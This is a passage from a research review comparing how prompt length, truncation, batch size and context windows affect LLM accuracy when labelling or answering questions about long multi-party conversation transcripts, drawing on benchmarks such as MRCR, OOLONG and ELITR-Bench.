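If length hurts performance, shortening a prompt should help, as long as the cuts leave in everything the model needs. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, compared two ways of cutting prompts to a quarter of their length: removing the middle regardless of its content, and removing only text the answer doesn't depend on. The main test was BABILong, which scatters simple facts about people, places and objects through passages from books. The table shows the percentage of 240 questions each model answered correctly.

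| Model | Whole prompt | Middle removed | Only irrelevant text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6 | 5.8 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5 | 15.8 | 42.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5 | 28.3 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 | 30.8 | 95.0 |

Removing the middle made every model much worse, because fewer than 1% of the prompts still contained all the facts. Removing only irrelevant text helped the two smaller models by 8 and 10 points and made almost no difference to the larger ones. The averages slightly understate the gains, because a quarter of the questions had no irrelevant text to remove.

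Arjmandi says Opus's results were flat because it was already at its ceiling, but a score of 72.5% leaves room to improve. On one of the harder kinds of question, which requires combining two facts, Opus scored 90% with no filler, 40% with prompts of 32,000 tokens and 35% after the careful cut to a quarter of that length. Each figure comes from only 20 questions, but 8,000 tokens of filler seems to have lowered the score as much as 32,000 did. A test that compares whole prompts with quarter-length prompts can't detect a loss that has already happened by 8,000 tokens. The loss may also come from the spacing between the two facts, because Opus was right at least 95% of the time on questions about a single fact, even after the cut from 32,000 tokens.

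On a test made of long chats, the careful cut lowered Sonnet's score by 11 points, even though it kept every exchange that, by Arjmandi's definition, the answer depended on. Arjmandi suggests that the deleted turns contained useful context. Someone trimming a transcript could also delete useful context, because a line that looks irrelevant may be the one a later utterance answers.

### Picking out one of eight identical requests

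That test is MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). The prompt is a long chat in which the user makes the same request several times, among many others, and gets a different reply each time. The model must reproduce one of those replies, such as the third. The score measures how closely the model's text matches the original. MRCR resembles labelling a transcript more than finding a planted sentence does, because the model must tell nearly identical turns apart by their order.

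OpenAI has published scores for the version with eight identical requests. *Introducing GPT-5.5*, released in April 2026, gives the scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. *GPT-6 Astra*, released that September, gives those for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

| Length of the chat in tokens | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 97.3 | 98.1 | – | – |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 91.4 | 93.0 | – | – |
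| 16,000 to 32,000 | 97.2 | 96.5 | – | – |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 90.5 | 90.0 | – | – |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 86.0 | 83.1 | – | – |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 79.3 | 87.5 | – | – |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 57.5 | 81.5 | 91.5 | 100.0 |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 96.3 |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were nearly perfect on the shortest chats and clearly worse once the chats reached 100,000 tokens. The scores don't fall smoothly, so differences of a few points between neighbouring rows mean little. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.2% on chats between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens and 32.2% on the longest chats. Within five months, GPT-6 Astra removed most of the remaining loss, so the decline in earlier models was evidently not caused by a fixed property of long prompts.

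As the chats in MRCR grow, the number of identical requests stays at eight but the number of other turns increases, so MRCR measures length and competition together. Models also produce only one reply per call, and OpenAI reports results at high reasoning settings. By contrast, the models that Ravi and colleagues tested had to produce about 197 labels at once, and most had no reasoning mode.

### The likely loss at 3,500 and 100,000 tokens

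At 3,500 tokens, length alone probably lowers scores by a few points. Du and colleagues report 16 comparisons with 3,750 tokens of white space or masked filler, covering two open models and four tasks. The losses range from 0.4 to 20 points, with a median of about 5, and Liu's results suggest that the fillers themselves caused some of the loss. GPT-4o, which Ravi and colleagues also tested, lost between 0 and 7 points at twice that length. GPT-5.5 scored within 2 points of perfect on MRCR at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, so any loss from length there was smaller than that.

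By comparison, the share of reply links that GPT-4.1 got right was 55 points lower with whole transcripts than with windows. Nobody has run these length tests on GPT-4.1, but GPT-4o's results suggest that length alone would lower its score by no more than 10 points. Length could also contribute indirectly if it made the model slightly more likely to skip a line, which would misalign the labels that follow.

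At 100,000 tokens, length is a more credible explanation for worse performance. On MRCR, GPT-5.4 scored 11 points lower and GPT-5.5 scored 15 points lower at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens than on the shortest chats. GPT-4o's score on the harder of the two *RULER* tasks fell by 8 points between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. Models up to the spring of 2026 could therefore plausibly lose 10 to 15 points when they have to choose among similar turns. This is an upper estimate for the effect of length alone, because longer chats also contain more competing text. GPT-6 Astra loses almost nothing on this kind of task, though it may still do worse on hard reasoning problems when the prompt is long.

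The length test most like whole-transcript prompting gives the model many separate items to process in one prompt. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) describes such a test, which kept the number of items constant but more than doubled the average prompt length by adding noise to every item. The models succeeded about as often as without the noise, and its position within each item made little difference.

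## Experiments that vary the window and the number of labels per call

*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* found that models did worse when a prompt contained more items, but that adding noise to the items did little harm. The researchers gave 16 models simple tasks, such as counting the positive reviews in a list, with between 2 and 2,000 items per prompt. They used only items that every model labelled correctly when given them one at a time. Success had a rank correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with the length of the prompt. Prompts with more items are also longer, so the researchers compared prompts with equal numbers of items. Among these, length did not significantly predict success (the correlations were between −0.05 and 0.12).

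These figures probably exaggerate the drop in accuracy per item, because a run succeeded only if the final answer was exactly right. A model that labels 99.5% of items correctly has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on 200 items, and less than a 1% chance on 1,000. The success rate could therefore collapse, as it did for every model by 2,000 items, even if accuracy per item hardly changed.

Transcripts have the same problem, because giving the model a whole transcript increases both the amount of conversation in the prompt and the number of labels per call. Researchers can vary the two separately, which gives four designs.

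| | One label per call | Many labels per call |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the conversation | sliding window | batch of utterances |
| Entire conversation | full transcript, one utterance to label | whole-transcript prompting |

The thread-labelling study compared the top-left design with the bottom-right one. The other two show which quantity matters more.

### Team dialogue in batches of up to 70

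Garces, Fernandez-Nieto and colleagues (2026) varied the number of utterances per call in *Scalable LLM-based Coding of Dialogue in Healthcare Simulation*. Their transcripts come from nursing students treating manikins in a simulated hospital ward. The model had to mark each utterance with one or more of six codes, such as questioning, acknowledging or escalation (asking for more help). The researchers wanted to run the model on a computer inside the hospital or university and have results in time for the discussion after each session, so they used a small model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

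They tried four prompts. The simplest had definitions and examples of the codes. Another added decision rules, a third added the rules and an instruction to consider the three preceding utterances, and a fourth added the rules and the roles of the speaker and listener. The table shows macro F1 for each prompt, and the time per session for the prompt with the instruction about preceding utterances.

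| Utterances per call | Examples only | Rules | Rules and preceding utterances | Rules and roles | Minutes per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 47.6 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 2.2 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 2.0 |
| 70 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 1.8 |

With rules in the prompt, the model labelled utterances about as well in batches of 20 as it did one at a time. When the prompt also included the preceding utterances, batching cut time and energy use by 95%, and Garces and colleagues recommend this combination. The model spent about 25 seconds on each utterance when it labelled them singly and just over one second in batches of 20, but the extra reasoning did not improve its score.

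The scores fell steeply beyond 40 utterances. At the thread-labelling corpus's average utterance length, 70 utterances would be only about 1,200 tokens, roughly a third of a whole transcript. Garces and colleagues suggest that long batches dilute the important signals and cite the lost-in-the-middle effect, but they don't report accuracy by position within the batch.

Their precision and recall figures suggest that the model was mostly omitting codes rather than putting them on the wrong lines. With rules alone, precision fell from 0.67 to 0.51 as the batch size rose from 1 to 70, while recall fell from 0.59 to 0.12. At 70, the model left out most of the codes, but about half of those it did assign were right. Misplaced codes would have lowered precision and recall by similar amounts, since each one is both a false positive and a missed code. With rules and roles, the time per session also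 nearly halved between batches of 40 and 70, which is consistent with the model writing shorter replies.

The answer format may have contributed, because the model had to write seven digits, each a zero or a one, for every utterance, or 490 digits for a batch of 70. It's also unclear how closely the batches resembled continuous talk, because Garces and colleagues removed the 65% of utterances that had no code. Neighbouring lines in a batch may therefore have been far apart in the session.

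### Tweets in batches of up to 1,000

Putting several inputs in one call is an established way to save money, because the instructions appear only once. *Batch Prompting* (2023) introduced the method and reported accuracy similar to or better than that of separate calls on ten standard datasets. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) tested much larger batches in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*. They had eight models classify 3,962 tweets about content moderation, with 1 to 1,000 tweets per call. The tasks included judging whether a tweet was relevant and which of six topics it concerned.

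Six of the eight models lost less than 2 percentage points between batches of 1 and 100. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, even in batches of 1,000 tweets. The other two models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, lost 27 to 36 points in the largest batches and often gave replies that the researchers' program couldn't read. They were also the only models running with a reasoning mode, which users can't turn off in either model.

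Pipal and colleagues also asked for several labels per tweet. With 25 tweets and 10 labels each, a call requires 250 labels, more than the 197 for an average transcript in the thread-labelling study. Yet every model except GPT-5-nano stayed within 2.2 points of its accuracy with one label per tweet. With 25 labels each, or 625 per call, the loss was between 1.6 and 6.1 points for the same seven models. (The researchers could score only four of the labels, because the rest were dummy tasks.)

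They then checked whether the loss with 25 labels came from the longer instructions. A control prompt was as long as the 25-label prompt but asked for only four labels and filled the remaining space with background text. All the models did as well with it as with the ordinary four-label prompt, although it was about 3,400 tokens longer. The extra text, almost exactly as long as an average transcript in the thread-labelling study, did no visible harm to these models' performance.

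### Why tweets may batch better than utterances

A tweet's meaning doesn't depend on the tweets around it. Pipal and colleagues also shuffled their tweets, and a mistake on one has no logical bearing on the next. The other tweets may even help, since several models labeled topics more accurately in larger batches. Pipal and colleagues suggest that seeing many tweets together clarifies the boundaries between categories.

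When a model labels reply links, the surrounding lines are both the evidence and the possible answers. In the teachers' exchange, the model must skip over Idris's question about lunches to link Mara's "I can sit at the back" to Tom's remark, then return to that question for the next link. Labelling 200 reply links therefore means relating each utterance to many others, whereas 200 tweets can be labelled independently.

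This doesn't explain the nursing results, though. Spotting a question takes little context, but the F1 score for questioning still fell from 0.80 to 0.30 with the rules-only prompt as the batch grew from 1 to 70. GPT-4.1's failure to mark "Elicit" utterances in whole transcripts is similar. The results for tweets and nursing dialogue more likely differ because of the models, since Garces and colleagues used a single small one and Pipal and colleagues mostly used newer commercial ones. Running the same models on both kinds of text would show whether that is the reason.

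### One label with more or less of the conversation

The opposite experiment asks for one label per call and changes how much of the conversation the model sees. Li and Chu (2026) did this in *Rethinking Meeting Effectiveness* with 130 recorded meetings averaging 31 minutes. They divided the meetings into 2,459 segments by topic and had people rate how much each segment achieved for the time it took. A model then rated one segment per call, with some of the surrounding segments as context.

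In Li and Chu's main comparison of window sizes, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B both did best with a window of 1, and Llama's agreement with people declined steadily as the context grew to the full transcript. Li and Chu also reported results for six model settings with windows of 1 and 3, and all six did worse with 3. Rank correlation with the human ratings fell least for Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode, from 0.61 to 0.58, and most for GPT-4o, from 0.63 to 0.56.

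More conversation can therefore hurt even when the model gives only one rating. Li and Chu suggest that the segments were complete enough to make extra context unnecessary. The extra context might also blur the judgement, for example if a productive discussion next to a dull segment raises the dull segment's rating. Going from one segment to three adds little text, so the harm seems more likely to come from interference by nearby content than from length.

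An older study, *Analyzing Large Language Models for Classroom Discussion Assessment* (Tran, Pierce and colleagues, 2024), found a small benefit from shorter excerpts. It used two 7-billion-parameter models to score 112 lessons on four qualities, such as how often the teacher pressed students for evidence. The models either counted the relevant moments or listed examples of them. They worked from the full transcript or from 1,000-token excerpts, and the researchers added up the counts from the excerpts. Excerpts improved agreement with human scores in all 16 comparisons, but only by 0.01 to 0.06 on weighted kappa. The gain could come from the shorter text or from having fewer moments to find in each excerpt.

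Windows of five turns, with a yes-or-no question about the last turn, did better still. Mistral, one of the two models, averaged 0.50 across the four qualities when it counted moments in full transcripts, 0.53 with excerpts and 0.57 with five-turn windows. Adding ten worked examples to the windows raised the average to 0.70, a bigger gain than any from cutting the transcript. The windows took about 230 seconds per lesson, compared with 10 for counting in the full transcript.

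### The entire discussion and one utterance to label

The design in *LLM-Assisted Automated Deductive Coding of Dialogue Data* (Na and Feng, 2025) best separates the size of the window from the number of labels per call. Each prompt contained a group's entire discussion and asked about a single utterance. The transcripts come from recordings of eight groups of three students working for an hour on questions about theories of education. The discussions average about 710 utterances (5,676 in total), more than three times as many as those in the thread-labelling study.

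The models labelled each utterance with an act, such as asking, answering, agreeing or building on an idea. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek's chat model all reached a kappa between 0.85 and 0.86. By comparison, GPT-4.1 scored 0.05 when it marked "Elicit" utterances for a whole transcript in one reply. "Ask" is close to "Elicit". The other acts depend more on context; for example, a remark counts as an answer only if somebody asked a question.

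This is good evidence that a long discussion in the prompt doesn't by itself stop a model from labelling utterances well. It isn't conclusive, because GPT-4o had first rewritten every utterance to make it clearer, turning a student's "validate" into "I think validation is about applying". The labelling models may therefore have needed the discussion much less. But GPT-4o was also given the entire discussion and rewrote one utterance per call, so it still had to find the relevant context. Na and Feng did not test shorter windows, which might have worked even better.

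The models did worse at identifying the larger activity an utterance belonged to, such as planning or developing a solution. Kappa for these labels was between 0.52 and 0.59, while two human coders reached 0.99. The long prompt could partly explain this, but so could the labels, since the larger activity is hard to tell from a remark like "You go first".

### Missing and misplaced labels

If the number of labels matters more than the amount of text, that may be because models lose track of their position in long lists. Early users of batching had already seen this problem. *OverPrompt* (2023) warns that a model given several inputs may return more or fewer outputs than inputs, and that simple rules can't repair the error afterwards. It recommends numbering the inputs and having the model return each label with its input's number.

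Line numbers need to be in the text because, according to *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026), positional encoding lets a model work with the relative positions of tokens but doesn't give it an explicit index for each. Without written numbers, any position the model gives is an informed guess. The plain transcripts in the thread-labelling study may have had no line numbers. If so, GPT-4.1 might have had to count up to 20 lines in a window but about 197 in a whole transcript.

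In one version of the multi-instance study, 12 of the models had to label every item before giving the total. In 171 of 4,620 runs, the model labelled only the first few items and left out the rest. This almost always happened with 500 or more items and was very rare at around 200. Models that did this rarely warned the user, and only 27 of the 171 replies suggested working in batches.

Labels that slip onto the wrong lines are harder to detect. In failed runs with mistakes on individual items, Grok 4 Fast averaged 117 mistakes, compared with 5.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A slipped list would produce this many errors, but so would a model that starts guessing partway through. Checking whether the wrong labels fit neighbouring items would distinguish the two, but the researchers don't report doing this.

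The tweet results suggest that recent models can keep track of which item they are labeling. Pipal and colleagues asked for the labels as a plain list in the order of the tweets, so skipping one tweet early on would have misaligned every label after it. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within 1.1 points at 1,000 tweets, which would be very unlikely if this had happened often. Misaligned labels are therefore a less likely explanation for the failure on whole transcripts, unless the transcripts had no line numbers or the older models were much worse at keeping track.

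### Instructions delivered in pieces

So far, smaller pieces have mostly helped or made little difference. But Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that splitting instructions over several turns of a chat can seriously hurt performance. One of their maths problems asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals one fact per turn.

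Across 15 models and six tasks, scores fell by 39% on average when the instructions were split into pieces and sent over several messages. When the models received the same pieces together in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original scores, so the rewording wasn't the main cause. Most of the drop came from inconsistency. The models' best attempts at a task were 16% worse, but the gap between their good and bad attempts more than doubled.

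According to Laban and Hayashi, the loss occurred partly because the models often gave a full answer before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on that answer in later turns. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last turns, a version of the lost-in-the-middle effect that applies to turns instead of documents.

In a further test, the user repeated every piece in one message at the end of the conversation. GPT-4o scored 76.6% on four of the tasks, compared with 59.1% without this reminder. But it scored 90.9% when it received the same pieces with no earlier conversation. The 14-point difference must come from what was already in the chat, including the model's own premature answers.

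The size of the loss depends on the task. Handa and Azad (2026) repeated the experiment in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* with factual questions, using ten models and adding systems that search for relevant documents at every turn. The average loss was 11.7% when the search used everything the user had said so far, and 16.3% when it used only the latest message. Some of the loss came from worse searches, because the pieces were worded differently from the original question. In other cases, the search found the right documents but the model failed to combine them. Repeating the earlier messages nearly removed the loss for some search methods.

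### Windows that pass on earlier labels

A sliding window avoids most of these problems if each call asks for one label and leaves out the model's earlier answers. The window usually contains all the evidence needed for that label. Whole-transcript prompting keeps the earlier answers in the model's context, as do windows that include the links already assigned, such as those in the thread-labelling study.

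When the labels are reply links, one mistake need not cause others. Suppose a model wrongly links Tom's "Twenty-six, two of them vegetarian" to Mara's offer to sit at the back. It can still correctly link Idris's "Only two?" to Tom's line, because a reply link identifies only the immediate parent. But the first mistake puts Idris's remark, and every later reply to it, in the coach thread. The single link error would therefore produce many errors when accuracy is measured on threads.

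Passing on imperfect labels can still help, as GPT-4.1's own thread labels did in the "Elicit" experiment. Na and Feng let a model revise its labels. GPT-4o compared each utterance with the next and changed the activity label if, for example, a question and its answer appeared to belong to different activities. It repeated this until nothing changed. This corrected 17% of the activity labels and raised their kappa from 0.64, the result of combining three models' votes, to 0.83. Unlike in the snowball conversations, the model was explicitly told to question its earlier answers and could see the whole discussion when it did.

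## Benchmarks built from real multi-party conversations

Most of the experiments so far use invented, rearranged or padded text, which lets researchers change one thing at a time. Benchmarks built from group conversations are less controlled. They show how much accuracy models lose on realistic questions about a long transcript, but rarely why. Datasets of very short dialogues help narrow down the cause, because an error in a dialogue of a dozen lines can't come from prompt length or buried evidence.

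### Counting dice rolls in game transcripts

Bertsch and colleagues built the benchmark OOLONG-real from transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show whose cast plays Dungeons & Dragons, a role-playing game in which dice decide whether an action succeeds. Fans have recorded the show's dice rolls and spells by hand, and the benchmark uses their records as the correct answers. Typical tasks are counting a certain player's rolls, finding the most common spell and listing the last three spells. Most are aggregation tasks, in which the model has to combine information from many places in the input.

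The talk is hard to follow even in short stretches. In one passage, the players call out the rolls that decide who acts first. There are only seven rolls, but the players mention many numbers, one player corrects 21 to 22, and the game master repeats some results. In another passage, a player attacks after misunderstanding a rule, takes the move back and rolls again. The two rolls count as one, so a model that counts announcements gets the wrong total.

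These are the scores, out of 100, for prompts with one, two and three episodes.

| Model | 55,000 tokens | 118,000 tokens | 175,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.7 | 55.0 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5 | 58.7 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.6 | 33.0 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.7 | 32.2 | 25.4 |
| o4-mini | 41.7 | 21.8 | 17.9 |

All six models did worse with more episodes, and none did well even with one. The models are unlikely to have memorised the fans' records. When Bertsch and colleagues named the episode but left out the transcript, the best of three models got six questions out of 100 right in its best run.

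A single episode is about 15 times as long as a transcript in the thread-labelling study. The other half of the benchmark, OOLONG-synth, has shorter prompts made of separate items, such as text messages or headlines, and asks how many belong to each category. On these, GPT-5 scored 85.6 at 8,000 tokens and 61.2 at 64,000, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.9 and 70.6. Strong models could therefore aggregate information fairly well at lengths closer to those of the student discussions.

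The newest models in the published OOLONG results are GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma-4-31B; no GPT-6 model is included. MRCR, which tests whether a model can tell identical requests apart, is a poor guide to OOLONG scores, so GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect MRCR scores don't mean it would do far better on OOLONG. GPT-5.2 also did very well on MRCR, yet it scored below the older GPT-5 on both halves of OOLONG.

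### Larger counts and lower scores

Some of the decline may come from the scoring rule. When the answer is a number, the score is

0.75^|y − ŷ|

where y is the true count and ŷ is the model's. A model that is off by one gets 0.75, and a model that is off by two gets 0.56. Because the rule uses the absolute error, the same percentage error costs more when there is more to count.

Suppose a model always misses one relevant roll in ten. If an episode has 20 relevant rolls, the model misses two and scores 0.56. With two episodes and 40 rolls, it misses four and scores 0.32. With three episodes and 60 rolls, it misses six and scores 0.18. The score falls by about two-thirds even though the model is just as good at spotting rolls.

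GPT-5's actual score fell by 38% between one episode and three, so the rule could account for much of its loss if most of the answers were large counts. It can't account for all the difficulty, because the hardest questions were about frequency, such as which type of roll was most common, and their answers are names or lists rather than totals. Gemini 3 Pro also lost less than a point between two episodes and three, although the rule alone would have lowered its score more.

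The questions also change with the number of episodes. Prompts with several episodes include requests to list the first spell in each one, and a longer list gives the model more chances to make a mistake. A fairer test of length would use only questions about one episode within a longer prompt, such as which spell came second in episode 2, because the answer stays the same length. Bertsch and colleagues found that most models struggled with such questions, except GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even these questions add a step, since the model must first find the right episode.

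### Missed items, refusals and unfinished answers

Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct category beside every item in OOLONG-synth to test whether models were misclassifying individual items or failing to combine them. This raised four models' scores by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gains were not consistently larger in longer prompts. They conclude that the main difficulty is finding the relevant items and adding them up.

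The scoring rule makes this result less clear than it looks. By the published averages, a prompt of 128,000 tokens holds about 2,200 text messages. If half were spam, a count that was wrong by 1% would score 0.04. Correct labels could therefore make a model's counts much more accurate while barely changing its score. But the rule doesn't affect questions such as which category is most common. A model that could use the labels well should have answered nearly all of those correctly.

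On the game transcripts, Bertsch and colleagues instead gave the models background knowledge, such as the level of each spell. GPT-5's score rose by 3.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.6, so missing background knowledge explains little of the loss.

A model that missed one event in ten throughout the transcript would get the total wrong even without a lost-in-the-middle effect. If the effect were strong, questions about the first or last spell in an episode should have been easy. Most models did poorly on the group that contains these questions, but it also includes questions about each character's first spell, which may come anywhere in the episode. Scoring the two kinds separately would be a simple way to test whether position affects performance on real conversation.

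Models lose some points by not attempting questions. With 256,000 tokens of synthetic items, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right. GPT-5.2 attempted 32%, often describing the task as impossible or impractical, and got 52.8% of those right. GPT-5 therefore answered about 37% of all the questions correctly, and GPT-5.2 about 17%. GPT-5.2 may have been more accurate on the questions it attempted because they were easier.

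Other models ran out of tokens while reasoning. At the same length, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no answer to 64% of the synthetic questions and Gemini 3 Pro returned none to 45%. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than random guessing on the synthetic half, even at 8,000 tokens, because it tended to classify items one by one and often never reached an answer. A question with a one-number answer can thus lead a reasoning model to write hundreds of labels, the same workload as in whole-transcript prompting. The Gemini models didn't run out of tokens on the game transcripts, so their drop in score there needs another explanation. GPT-5-nano scored about the same on the game transcripts at low and high reasoning effort.

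Searching for the relevant lines also failed to help. Bertsch and colleagues had GPT-5 search the transcript by keyword and run code, for up to five steps, instead of reading it all. It scored 16 points lower than with the full transcript on one episode, and 18 points lower on two. A player announcing a roll may say only "Ten", which gives a keyword search almost nothing to match.

### Questions about single moments in a meeting

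Models do much better when the answer is in one place. ELITR-Bench has 271 questions about recorded project meetings, such as who is leaving the project or when applications are due. The transcript of an hour-long meeting is about 20,000 tokens. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (Shinde, Besacier and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition that used 130 of these questions. As a baseline, the organisers gave several models the whole transcript and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 1 to 10.

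GPT-4o averaged 7.74, Llama-3.1-8B 7.08 and Llama-3.2-3B 6.33. Llama-3.1-8B lost 24 points on multiple-choice questions when Du and colleagues added essays to the prompt, yet here it answered many questions about a transcript several times as long as a student discussion. These scores show that a small model can use a whole meeting to answer one specific question. Nobody tested the baselines on short excerpts, so we don't know how much the length lowered their scores.

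*GETALP@AutoMin 2025* (Kang, Vartampetian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also used Llama-3.1-8B but gave it only selected sentences. The system generates questions that each sentence might answer. It then selects sentences that resemble the user's question, or whose generated questions do, along with the sentences just before and after them. This version averaged 4.55 in the competition, 2.5 points below the same model with the whole transcript.

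Part of the gap comes from the model failing to find the answer. Asked about the delay of a language-identification system, it replied that the delay wasn't explicitly stated, although the correct answer was three seconds. But the automatic grading also seems to have scored short answers too low. When asked who was leaving, the system named the right person in a full sentence. Kang and colleagues' own automatic judge gave answers like this 2 out of 10, while human graders gave them 8 or 10. Across all the questions, the humans' average was 5.65 and that judge's was 4.09. Measuring the true gap would require human grades for the whole-transcript answers.

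Meeting summaries are even harder to score. In the same competition, GPT-4 rated how well each summary covered the meeting's main topics, but its ratings correlated at only 0.17 with earlier human ratings. Counting the words each summary shared with a reference summary did better, at about 0.3. Neither measure is good enough to show whether a model's summaries leave out too much of the middle of a meeting.

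### Finding a quotation in a day of Congress

Transcripts of speeches in the US Congress are also multi-party, though speakers take longer and more orderly turns than in a meeting. *TimeStampEval* (McCammon, 2025) tested models on a transcript of about 2,800 sentences and 120,000 tokens, with start and end times for every sentence. The models had to find a quotation and return its start and end times.

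Six models from the Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 families did worst on quotations from the last third of the transcript. In the best layout, they averaged 88.1% in the first third and 79.2% in the last. A U-shaped curve would rise towards the end. But all the quotations came from one transcript, so the wording of the passages could explain the difference. When McCammon tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten transcripts, it scored about 99% in the first third, 95.4% in the middle and 97% in the last. These scores form a shallow U, with a dip about as large as recent models show on Wikipedia passages.

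The layout of the prompt mattered more than where the quotation appeared in the transcript. When each sentence came after its times, putting the quotation before the transcript instead of after it raised accuracy by 14 to 16 points for passages of two to five sentences. A likely reason is the causal mask, which prevents the network from using the quotation while processing the transcript if the quotation comes last. OOLONG puts its questions only after the transcript, which saves money when many questions share a prompt but may lower the scores.

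McCammon also counted answers in which a start or end time was off by exactly one sentence. These made up 12% to 16% of answers when the times came before each sentence and the quotation came last, but only about 5% when the text and the quotation came first. In these cases the model found the right passage but copied a time from the neighbouring line. This is good evidence that models can attach a correct judgement to the wrong line of a real transcript, as GPT-4.1 may have done with reply links, and that formatting affects how often they do it.

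Models found exact quotations almost perfectly once McCammon gave them a short excerpt that contained the passage. McCammon concludes that input length is a major cause of errors. But selecting the excerpt also does most of the searching for the model, as trimming a chat history does. Length alone did little harm to Gemini 2.5 Flash's performance up to about 400,000 tokens, and it still found 84% of exact quotations at 900,000.

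### One fact or several in a year of work chats

The contrast between single facts and combined ones is clearest in a benchmark of workplace group chats from *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has five projects, each with a simulated year of messages between about 38 people in several groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the messages, so the conversations aren't real, but they include overlapping topics and decisions that people later revise. The project histories average about 845,000 tokens each.

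The models answered questions either from the full history or from only the messages that contained the evidence. The table shows the percentage they got right.

| Question | GPT-4.1-mini, full history | GPT-4.1-mini, evidence only | Gemini 3 Flash, full history | Gemini 3 Flash, evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 83.6 | 99.5 | 97.7 | 98.1 |
| Several linked facts | 2.4 | 98.0 | 26.5 | 88.4 |
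| Time between two events | 7.0 | 60.0 | 45.0 | 54.3 |

A question with several linked facts might ask what the person responsible for one task did after finishing it. The model has to find out who was responsible, then find that person's next task in another conversation. GPT-4.1-mini could nearly always do this from the right messages and almost never from the full history. (The paper's abstract gives 26% as the accuracy with the evidence supplied, but in the results this is Gemini's score on the full history.)

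In the thread-labelling study, GPT-4.1-mini reached a kappa of only 0.08 on whole student transcripts. The same model answered 84% of single-fact questions about a year of group chat, which was more than 200 times as long as a transcript. Unless nearly all those facts came near the beginning or end of the year, the model can't be generally unable to use the middle of a conversation. One of the biggest of the many differences between the tasks is that each chat question needed one answer, while a student transcript needed about 197.

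Hu, Chen and colleagues also found that average accuracy fell from 54.5% for questions about one group to 33.6% for two and 19.7% for three. They conclude that the main problem is tracking who said what across groups, rather than the length of the history. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the history was the same length for every question, and questions about more groups tend to need more facts. Removing the other messages raised GPT-4.1-mini's score from 2.4% to 98%, so the amount of surrounding conversation evidently mattered, whether because of its length or because of the similar messages in it.

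Four memory systems, which store parts of the history and retrieve a few for each question, shortened the prompt to between 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. The best, MemOS, raised GPT-4.1-mini's average across all question types from 37.4% to 42.6% but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's from 72.6% to 59.3%. The shorter prompt helped the weaker model by giving it less text to sort through, but it also left out evidence that the stronger model could have used.

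Questions about time stayed hard even when the models saw only the relevant messages, because those messages can leave it unclear when a task ended. Colleagues may announce too early that a task is finished, or archive it a day after it ends, so a model working out how long it took must decide which message to rely on.

### Reply links in scenes of 13 lines

Very short dialogues show how much of the difficulty remains when length is not a factor. In *DraDDP*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled reply links in 495 scenes from the first season of the television comedy *Friends*. A scene has about 13 utterances on average, and 82% of the links go to the previous utterance. Human annotators agreed closely on the links (kappa 0.91).

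General-purpose models did surprisingly badly. Given only the text, GPT-4o had a link F1 of 78.1, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B each scored about 71.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also received the video, scored 68.2. If each utterance has roughly one link, linking every utterance to the previous one would score about 82. GPT-4o must therefore have got some of the easiest links wrong, even though the whole conversation would fit on a page.

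Models trained for the task scored about 85, only slightly better than the rule. The scores for a text-only version based on Qwen2.5 follow the share of links between neighbouring utterances almost exactly. The shares below come from the whole dataset, and the scores come from the test set.

| Speakers in the scene | Links to the previous utterance, % | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 88.6 | 88.9 |
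| 3 to 6 | 80.2 | 80.8 |
| 7 or more | 78.1 | 79.9 |

Larger groups interrupt one another more and return to earlier lines more often, and the model loses about as many points as there are extra distant links. We would expect this from a model that has learnt mainly to link neighbouring lines. It also fits the thread-labelling study, in which GPT-4.1, probably working with short windows, did well on backchannels and answers but poorly on resumed remarks.

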